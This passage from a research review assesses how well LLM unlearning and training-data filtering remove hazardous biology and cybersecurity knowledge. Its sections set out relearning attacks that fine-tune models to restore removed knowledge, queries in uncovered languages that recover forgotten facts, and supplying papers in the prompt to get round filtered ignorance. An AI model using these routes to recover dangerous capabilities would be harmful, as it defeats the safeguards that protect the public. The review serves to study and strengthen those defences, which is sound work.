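for every retain example *x* used in the calculation, where the dot product is adjusted to the optimiser. To a first approximation, the step therefore leaves the loss on those examples unchanged. The error grows with the square of the step size, and the guarantee doesn't cover knowledge that the examples fail to represent. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) uses a similar projection for developers who have only a small retain set.

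Zhou and colleagues improved both forgetting and retention on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Adding the projection to SimNPO on a Llama model with 3 billion weights lowered a score for how easily someone could extract memorised answers from 0.25 to 0.11 on the forget set, and raised it from 0.61 to 0.80 on the retain set. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test knowledge from pretraining, the projection changed SimNPO's results by less than a quarter of a percentage point. It raised NPO's MMLU accuracy by one point, but also raised its accuracy on the hazardous questions by two. The main experiments don't include a relearning attack.

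A closer relative of RepSelect comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They look for the small weight change that raises the forget loss most while keeping the KL divergence on the retain set within a limit. The solution is

$$\delta\theta \propto H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_f,$$

where *L_f* is the forget objective and the matrix *H_r* describes how quickly the divergence grows when the weights move in each direction. Since *H_r* is far too large to calculate in full, their method, K-FADE, approximates it from the covariances of activations and output gradients. The variant of RepSelect that Sondej and colleagues recommend follows from nearly the same derivation.

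K-FADE is very selective by the usual measures. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did. Across 30,000 general instructions, its average KL divergence from the original model was 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU. But McKinney and colleagues report that fine-tuning on various datasets weakens the unlearning. They suggest storing the update and applying it again after each round of fine-tuning. A company can do this when users fine-tune the model through its own interface, but it can't make someone who has downloaded the weights do it.

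Two methods with nearly the same mathematics have led to different conclusions about robustness. The forget sets may explain part of the difference. K-FADE used excerpts from research papers, and Sondej and Yang observe that existing forget sets of this kind consist mostly of harmless text. They found that writing only the essential fact into each sentence greatly reduced disruption. The two studies also used different models, losses and attacks, so it isn't yet clear which difference matters. But the K-FADE results suggest that an edit can have a small average effect on retained text without being hard to reverse.

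### Damage in rare places

Editing low-variance directions may also move the damage to rare knowledge, where standard tests are least likely to find it. For example, one of the supposedly forget-specific directions in Sondej and colleagues' analysis responded to reverse genetics for a rotavirus, a technique vaccine developers might also need to know about.

The most relevant check used 57 passages of general biology. The overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell only from 31.3% to 30.8%, which suggests that the edit did little damage to biology as a whole. The check did not test whether the model can still answer questions about virology, where RMU did much of its damage.

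McKinney and colleagues examined individual outputs and found that K-FADE left most answers nearly unchanged but made the model produce gibberish on a small share of prompts, which is damage that is hard to see in an average. The worst cases tended to involve cell biology, virology and genetics. RepSelect may not have this problem, but its low average divergence doesn't rule it out.

A very narrow edit may also miss other versions of the target. Sondej and Yang found that the weight change for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France had a similarity of 0.54 with the change for the same fact in German, but only 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese. They conclude that a developer would need to unlearn a fact separately in some languages. Otherwise, an attacker could ask for it in a language the forget set didn't cover.

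### From a few hundred facts to a field

The largest WMDP forget set in these experiments covered 298 questions. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and that experts would have to write much of the forget set. Because the forget set would list dangerous facts, they would have to keep it secret.

CIR and RepSelect could also work less well on a larger forget set, because they preserve whatever its sentences have in common. With a few hundred scattered facts, this is mostly general biology and grammar. If the forget set covered all of expert virology, its sentences would also share the field's main ideas, and the methods would protect those too. Someone who wanted to build a virus might find those ideas more useful than the name of a particular strain.

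### Would a longer attack succeed?

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a theory of how quickly different parts of an edit wear off. Using a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to small weight changes, it estimates the share of the edit along direction *i* that an attacker reverses in *T* steps as

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_i^2\,T),$$

where σ_i² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose an attacker reverses 95% of the edit along a strong direction in ten steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps would reverse only 3%, and reaching 95% would take 1,000 steps.

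By this formula, editing weak directions only delays recovery. The paper adds that the delay might be much longer in practice, because weak directions hold details that differ from one sentence to the next. The gradients from an attacker's related examples therefore mostly cancel out along them. An attacker with texts containing the missing facts doesn't face this obstacle, but could teach the same facts to a model that never had them. In the WMDP experiments, the attacker made 100 passes through the related facts, and accuracy on the biology questions after CIR and MCU never rose far above guessing. Sondej and colleagues used only ten passes against RepSelect, with a learning rate chosen so that recovery levelled off within that time.

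These results also conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who saw lasting forgetting in their main experiments only when the model had lost nearly everything. Both sets of results could be right. The older methods that Xu and colleagues tested mostly edit strong, shared directions. An attacker's data can repair moderate damage there, but extreme damage leaves too little of the model to repair. CIR and RepSelect avoid most of those directions, so they can make forgetting last without such extreme damage.

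## Does it help to edit only the weights that store the knowledge?

RepSelect works on directions in a model's activations, each of which involves many weights. A more direct approach is to find the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and change only those. If a virology protocol were stored only in a small set of weights with no other function, erasing them would preserve the model's knowledge of vaccine science and leave no intact copy of the protocol for an attacker to recover. This approach depends on the knowledge being concentrated in weights that can be found and that store little else.

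### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

The best-known way to locate a fact is causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the tokens of the name lowers that probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers carry the fact.

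Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts this way and then overwrote each with a false one, trying the edit at several layers. The edits didn't work best at the layers where tracing found the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For other kinds of edit, including erasing the fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2%.

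Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. That would explain why where the edit is made hardly affects whether the model's answer changes. But an override may suppress the original fact without removing it, and they didn't test whether the facts came back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing favours the components that turn a fact into an answer over the earlier MLPs that look the fact up. To find the lookup layers for athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer's activations and noted where the probes began to predict the sport correctly. They then edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, and retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes.

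For the other half, retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers when the edit had changed the lookup layers, and up to 63% when it had changed components chosen by causal tracing. After the tracing-guided edits, probes could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the location of an edit affects its robustness, but it comes from one task with only three possible answers. On the other tasks, the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

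### When the right weights are no better

A localisation method can fail because it finds the wrong weights or because finding the right ones doesn't help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They worked with value vectors, the rows of an MLP's second matrix, which the MLP adds to its output in varying amounts. They used three published methods, each of which selected the 10% of value vectors most relevant to some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Unlearning with NPO on a random 10% balanced forgetting and retention better overall than unlearning on any of the three selections, although some differences were tiny.

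They then built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored, by training only a random 10% of the value vectors on the forget set. They unlearned it by editing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the difference between the two choices was never statistically significant. The vectors that didn't store the knowledge could also be trained to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had not been trained on the forget set, about as well as the vectors that did.

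Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning attack, so their result concerns only selectivity. An edit in the wrong place can look successful until someone retrains the model. This happened when Deeb and Roger edited only the layers that didn't hold the birthdays.

### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether removed knowledge could be recovered from models in which its location was known. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on general text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. With subsets of 1% or 2%, the models failed to memorise enough of the data. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while general text could update all of them. Three groups formed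 the forget set and the other three formed the retain set.

Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's subsets has a higher change score than a random weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method was SimNPO, at 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both try to locate the knowledge before editing, scored 0.500. Boglioni and colleagues built an oracle that could edit only the right weights. It used plain gradient ascent with a retain term and scored 0.915.

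The table shows the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-weight model. The second and third columns give the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

| Method | Precision | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
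| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

MemFlex matched the oracle on everything except precision and the probability assigned to the retained answers. The oracle model assigned those answers a probability of 99.9%, while the MemFlex model assigned them almost none, even though it still ranked the correct tokens highest.

To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on data about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles. A profile counted as leaked if the correct detail appeared even once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle's edit. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, but in the larger model it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points for every type of data. The oracle's edit never lowered them by more than 1.5 points.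 It was therefore at least as robust as SimNPO with a small fraction of the damage, which should be hard to achieve if the tradeoff thesis is right.

The attack was mild, however, because it trained only the last two layers. The researchers had excluded those layers from the subsets, so the attack couldn't rebuild anything in the weights that had stored the profiles. An attacker with the weights could train all of them. The forget and retain sets also always contained different types of data, so a model might have to forget email addresses while keeping licence numbers. Keeping other people's email addresses would have been a harder test of selectivity, but the researchers separated the data types because some methods did badly otherwise.

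The comparison between the oracle and SimNPO also lacks a control. The oracle was given the location of the knowledge, but it also differed from SimNPO in its loss function and in how many weights it could change. Running the oracle's method on an equally large random set of weights would show how much the location mattered. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control, but they didn't test it with a relearning attack. Boglioni and colleagues ran an attack without the control, so these two studies can't establish whether the oracle's robustness came from changing the right weights.

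### Separate by design

The oracle's success shows what a developer can do once knowledge is stored separately, but the knowledge in an ordinary model may not be. Before the model saw any of the profiles, Boglioni and colleagues chose which weights would store them and blocked every other weight from learning them. Ordinary training has no such block, so training on papers about reverse genetics and papers about vaccines can change the same weights.

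The content was also unusually easy to isolate, because nothing else the model knows depends on an invented person's email address. A virology protocol is harder to isolate because it draws on ideas used throughout the field. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store knowledge in one place, and suggest that developers confine sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

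Knowing where a fact is stored may not tell a developer where to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted 36 invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B, each through either the model's own weights or a small LoRA adapter. Their localisation score distinguished the two routes almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale as *LACUNA*'s precision. But editing the adapter gave a better balance of forgetting and damage for 35 of the 36 facts, so the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of them, about what chance would give.

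The best way to choose weights also depends on the loss function. When Qian and colleagues compared ten methods in *LACUNA*'s larger model, the one that ranked first with NPO ranked eighth with SimNPO. They didn't test relearning either, so editing the weights that store the knowledge might still have a longer-lasting effect in cases where it looked worse.

### Which text uses each weight?

*Distance Is Not Enough* compares how much the forget and retain sets use each weight, without trying to locate where a fact is stored. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that image classifiers resist relearning better when unlearning moves their weights far from the original. But weights can also move far without any useful unlearning. Adding random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B moved the model nearly as far as a successful edit did, but its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only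 from 58.3% to 56.2%.

Let *W_ij* be the weight that connects input *j* of a matrix to output *i*, and let *x_j* be the typical size of that input, measured separately on forget text (*f*) and retain text (*r*). The importance of the weight to each is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text scores about 2 for forgetting and 0.125 for retention. The Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) then compares these scores with the squared changes that unlearning made:

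$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos\big(F,(\Delta W)^2\big)-\cos\big(R,(\Delta W)^2\big).$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the weights with the highest scores. FRAG is therefore high when an edit concentrates on weights that matter mostly for the forget set.

Such an edit should last because the gradient for *W_ij* is zero on text that doesn't activate input *j*, so fine-tuning on that text leaves the weight at its edited value. For example, an input that responds only to details of reverse genetics would stay at zero while an attacker fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles about rivers.

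The protection weakens when the attacker has forget-set data, because that text reactivates the silent inputs. In practice, few inputs are completely silent on either kind of text. Fine-tuning might also restore the answer through other weights, without changing the edited ones. Lee and colleagues found that several different sets of weights could produce the same forgetting, and the same may be true of relearning.

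*Distance Is Not Enough* tests FRAG on 30 models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors, excluding any models that had collapsed. FRAG's rank correlation with recovery after an attack was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for weight distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made with FRP, the paper's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

The scores listed for the individual models don't reproduce the FRAG correlations, though. They give roughly −0.6 for all 30 models and −0.3 without FRP, while the same tables do reproduce the −0.36 correlation for distance. Most of the remaining correlation comes from a difference between two groups of methods. Methods that prune weights (set them to zero) score far higher on FRAG than methods that change all the weights a little, and their models also recover less of the removed knowledge. The paper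 acknowledges that FRAG ranks methods of the second kind only coarsely, so a developer choosing between RMU and NPO would learn little from it.

### What pruning costs

The paper's unlearning method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), applies the same idea. Within each row of an MLP matrix, it ranks the weights by their importance to the forget set, with an optional penalty for importance to the retain set and a bonus for size. It then sets the top few percent to zero. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. The attack was one pass of fine-tuning on retain data. Selective Pruning is an older method that removes whole neurons.

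| Method | Cybersecurity, before / after attack | MMLU, before / after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% / 58.1% | 78.8% / 79.2% |
| RMU | 47.9% / 55.2% | 78.2% / 79.1% |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5% / 51.3% | 76.4% / 77.1% |
| FRP | 42.9% / 41.7% | 66.8% / 70.7% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 24.5% / 27.5% | 72.6% / 69.3% |

FRP cut the model's above-chance accuracy on the targeted knowledge by about half, and the attack recovered none of that loss. FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points, while RMU lowered it by less than one. But RMU lost most of its effect under the attack, as it has in many other tests.

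In the last row, gradient ascent with a retain term forgot more than FRP, kept more of its MMLU score before the attack, and regained only three points after it. The paper labels this model degenerate and excludes it from the ranking. Leaving it out may be right, since multiple-choice scores can hide a model's inability to write sensibly about a subject, but the evidence for FRP comes from the same tests.

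FRP looks better when the models being compared are similarly damaged. On TOFU with a small Llama model, the paper varied the strength of both FRP and RMU and compared versions with similar general ability. The RMU models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as the FRP models. So FRP seems to offer a better tradeoff than RMU, at least among models that have already lost some ability.

Longer attacks still succeed. After one pass through both the forget and retain sets, a score for how easily someone could extract the forgotten answers was 0.12 for FRP, 0.46 for RMU and 0.07 for a filtered reference model that had never known the answers. After ten passes, the scores were 0.75, 1.00 and 0.37, respectively. FRP slowed relearning considerably, but the pruned model still relearned the answers much faster than the reference model learned them.

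### Why a selective method does so much damage

*Distance Is Not Enough* points out that nearly every weight is used for both the forget set and the retain set. A high FRP score therefore means only that a weight matters more to the forget set than to the retain set, and setting that weight to zero removes what it did for both. RepSelect can avoid some of this damage because a direction combines many inputs, so knowledge may be fairly separate along a direction even when it is spread over weights that all have other uses.

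FRP also prunes the same share of every row in every MLP matrix, whether or not that row contains weights that mostly serve the forget set. Once it has pruned the weights most specific to the forget set, it moves on to shared ones. On TOFU, pruning 0.5% of the MLP weights left the small Llama model with a utility score of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the reference model, but the answers it was meant to forget were still fairly easy to extract. Pruning 3% made them about as hard to extract as from the reference model, but lowered utility to 0.41. Pruning 10% lowered utility to 0.14.

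The retain sample is another weak point. FRP estimates importance from only 400 short passages, about 100,000 tokens, so it may underestimate the importance of a weight needed for questions about law if the sample contains no legal text.

FRP ran on the 14-billion-weight model with its penalty for harming retained knowledge switched off, but turning the penalty on would not necessarily solve this, because adjusting it trades utility against robustness. On the small Llama model, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.15 increased utility from 0.38 to 0.49 but also nearly doubled how much an attacker could extract, from 0.085 to 0.157. An appendix describes the setting as having the opposite effect, so the direction of its effect is uncertain.

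Some of the damage was avoidable, however. The fine-tuning attack on the 14-billion-weight model raised its MMLU score from 66.8% to 70.7% without bringing back any of the cybersecurity knowledge. A developer could recover those four points by doing the same fine-tuning before release, though the model would still score about eight points below the original.

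## Does training a network without the knowledge avoid the tradeoff?

Pruning damages a trained model because almost every weight does something useful. A developer can avoid editing the weights by removing the unwanted text from the data before training. The resulting filtered reference model is the natural standard for judging removal because an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch.

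When developers filter the training data instead of editing the trained model, selectivity depends on the filter. If it discards only papers on reconstructing viruses, the model can still learn vaccine science from everything else, but if it discards every page that mentions a virus, the model will be ignorant of far more than the developers intended.

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. Recall, *r*, is the share of target documents that it catches. Precision, *p*, is the share of its catch that really is target material. If target documents make up a share π of the data, the legitimate documents lost amount to

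$$\pi r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the data. With π at 1% and recall at 98%, a precision of 50% costs about 1% of the data in legitimate text, and a precision of 10% costs almost 9%. Making a filter stricter raises recall but usually lowers precision, so filtering has a tradeoff of its own.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of filtering. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-answering exercises. They tried to filter out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

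The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a small classifier. The blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set. Any document containing at least two of these terms goes to the classifier, which either keeps or drops it. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and drops every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the final mix. The "weak" filter does the same to the web pages but uses the classifier on the final mix, where it dropped 5.0%. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

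| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the tester compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Both filtered models did about as well as guessing (25%) on this test. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come partly from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues had already excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the remaining questions probably still contain some clues. They also checked whether the filtered models were less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra training on almost 99,000 such questions raised the biology scores of the filtered and unfiltered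 models equally, by about two points.

### What else did the filter throw away?

The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but it also caught many other documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 web documents it had caught, and their counts imply that only 11% contained the target knowledge. If that sample is representative, the filter discarded legitimate documents that made up about 7.5% of all the web pages.

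The classifier also made odd mistakes, dropping documents such as a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Losing these hardly affects general test scores, presumably because many other pages cover basketball and oil. Fewer pages cover specialised biology, so lost documents on that subject are harder to replace.

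O'Brien and colleagues measured adjacent knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They describe filtering's effects on general ability as minor, but their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the adjacent test because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Excluding virology is reasonable if it counts as part of the target, but the test then misses the knowledge a vaccine developer would most want to keep. RMU did far more damage to virology than to college biology, so a filter could do the same and still look fairly selective on this test.

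### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

*Deep Ignorance* attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. It compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than any of the circuit-broken models, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

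However, all the attack runs used the same learning rate. This matters because TAR looked very robust at one learning rate and failed at another. The published curves also average four runs instead of showing the most successful attack. Rosati and colleagues have since disputed whether removing information is enough to make relearning slow.

An attack of ten thousand steps also takes little compute. It took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training one of the models took roughly 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This argument is weaker if the attacker can use published papers, as the researchers did.

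### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Someone who connects such a model to a search tool could therefore get help with material it never learned, although they would have to find that material first.

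Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using an abstract supplied with the question. It also made the model more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks that alter its activations. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. Circuit breaking would also hinder a doctor who pastes in a virology paper. Because a filtered model without circuit breaking can still use what it reads, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use papers.

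Teaching the model falsehoods didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the forget set with wrong facts and added it to the last stage of training, hoping to make relearning harder than filtering alone did. The models relearned slightly more slowly by one measure, but they often scored higher on the biology questions than models with filtering alone, perhaps because any text that sounds like biology helps a model guess.

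### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if the article is about greenhouse farming and mentions *E. coli* only once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

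The researchers labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activation, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the training data. In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

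They trained models with 521 million weights on data after filters had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At equal loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than models trained with document filtering. Token filtering's advantage over no filtering also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

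Loss on medical text overstates how well a method removes knowledge if the method stops the model from learning to predict exactly those tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions. Even a filter as fine as token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but it had no visible effect on other subjects. The medical questions included virology, so this experiment also doesn't test whether a model can keep virology while losing something narrower.

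Their relearning test was better tuned than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. For each model, they chose the learning rate that let it match the unfiltered model on medical text in the fewest steps. The table compares how much fine-tuning data the largest models needed. The baseline is an unfiltered model with RMU applied.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
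| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Document filtering was barely more robust than RMU here, which seems inconsistent with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The reason isn't clear because the studies differ in model size, target, filter and attack. The attacks also had different goals, and catching up on all of medicine is a larger task than answering some questions about dangerous biology. But the gap between RMU and every kind of filtering widened as models grew, so results from small models may understate filtering's advantage in larger ones.

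Filtering could make a model harder to control if the model no longer recognises the subjects it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford found that whether this happens depends on the type of filter. After the same refusal training, models trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

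### Imitating a model that never knew

A developer who wants a filtered model might train an existing model to behave exactly like one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in two small settings in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In the first, a model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean, and the target for removal was Korean. In the second, a model learned arithmetic, and the target was multiplication and division. For each setting, they also trained a filtered reference model on data that excluded the target.

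They then trained two students to match the filtered model's output probabilities on both the retain and forget sets. One student started as the original model, which had already learned the target, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up nearly indistinguishable from the filtered model by KL divergence. Next, they fine-tuned all three models on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that started as the original model relearned the target quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the filtered model did.

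This is very strong evidence that you can't tell from a model's outputs how robust its unlearning is. By any test of outputs, the first student had completely lost the target knowledge and kept everything the filtered model had. The result also complicates Sondej and Yang's view that poor selectivity makes removal fragile, since here removal was fragile without any measurable disruption at the end of training. They could reply that the disruption was inside the network, where output tests can't detect it.

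The second student suggests a practical method. Developers who need to unlearn a real model don't have a filtered one to copy, since they could use that model instead. But they can unlearn the model by an ordinary method and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those no longer show any knowledge of Korean, the student can't learn Korean from them, even though the teacher's weights still hold it.

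Lee and colleagues tried distillation after unlearning with RMU and two other methods. Each distilled student relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes about as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. The method needed far less labelling than filtering does, because the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and distillation used none.

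Distillation makes forgetting more durable but does not improve selectivity, because the student copies the teacher's mistakes. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher solved only 62% of the permitted problems and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden ones. With MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, the teacher solved 80% of the permitted problems and 1.3% of the forbidden ones. The RMU teacher's student was also less robust than the MaxEnt teacher's. A virology model distilled after RMU would presumably inherit the damage to harmless virology, and its weights would contain no intact knowledge for later training to restore.

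### Partly erasing the network

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model and then repair it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), first unlearns the target by an ordinary method, which gives weights θ_s. It then makes a damaged copy,

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N,$$

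where *N* is random noise of the kind that normally fills a network before training. Finally, it trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. In the main experiments, this stopped once the copy regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

The setting α determines how much of the old network is kept. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the copy is an entirely new network. If a weight is 0.5, the noise drawn for it is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the change in this example comes from shrinking the weight. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered little at most values of α.

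Raising α made the model more robust and the repair longer. The robustness scale runs from 0 for ordinary unlearning to 1 for the filtered model. In the Korean experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent, and even α = 0.2 helped. In the arithmetic experiment, the benefit was meaningful only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain. It also balanced retained ability and robustness better than SAM and another method designed to resist relearning.

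The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, at α = 0.25. It slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material in all their tests, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between resistance to relearning and MMLU scores. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, because the distillation data was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining data.

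That explanation is plausible, and a developer with the original data could test it. But the difference in targets could also explain the results. Korean is easy to tell apart from English, and the developer knows exactly which problems involve multiplication. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so the first step may do more damage, which distillation then copies. The experiments changed both the target and the amount of repair, so they can't separate the two explanations.

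### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies have also used filtering on large commercial models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, while trying to keep general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

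The reduction is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering lowered knowledge of the target to the level of guessing on one test. AsiaOne also reports that the filtered Kimi still outperformed its predecessor. However, Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking, which is a more modest aim than removing the knowledge.

The 81% measures the ability that remains before any attack. It doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the other nine and a half points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's pretraining data, the weights could still hold whatever K3 learned about hacking, and we could learn little from this case about models that never saw the material.

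Hacking may also be a poor target for filtering. Most of the skills an attack requires, such as reading a large program, noticing a mistake and writing code to test it, are also needed to fix the mistake. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an open problem for this reason. They find that filtering has worked best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for niche scientific topics. One attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, though published accounts of such models often omit how much text the developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it appears in only a few documents, while a model can learn a tone or a habit of compliance from almost any text. Hacking skill probably falls between the two.

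### The price of leaving knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids damaging a trained model's weights, but it still involves a tradeoff. With a given classifier, a stricter filter removes more of the target knowledge but also more of the other data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter filtering made models worse at medicine, the target domain, and also somewhat worse at everything else. Better classifiers improved the tradeoff across the whole range of strictness, as better loss functions do for unlearning.

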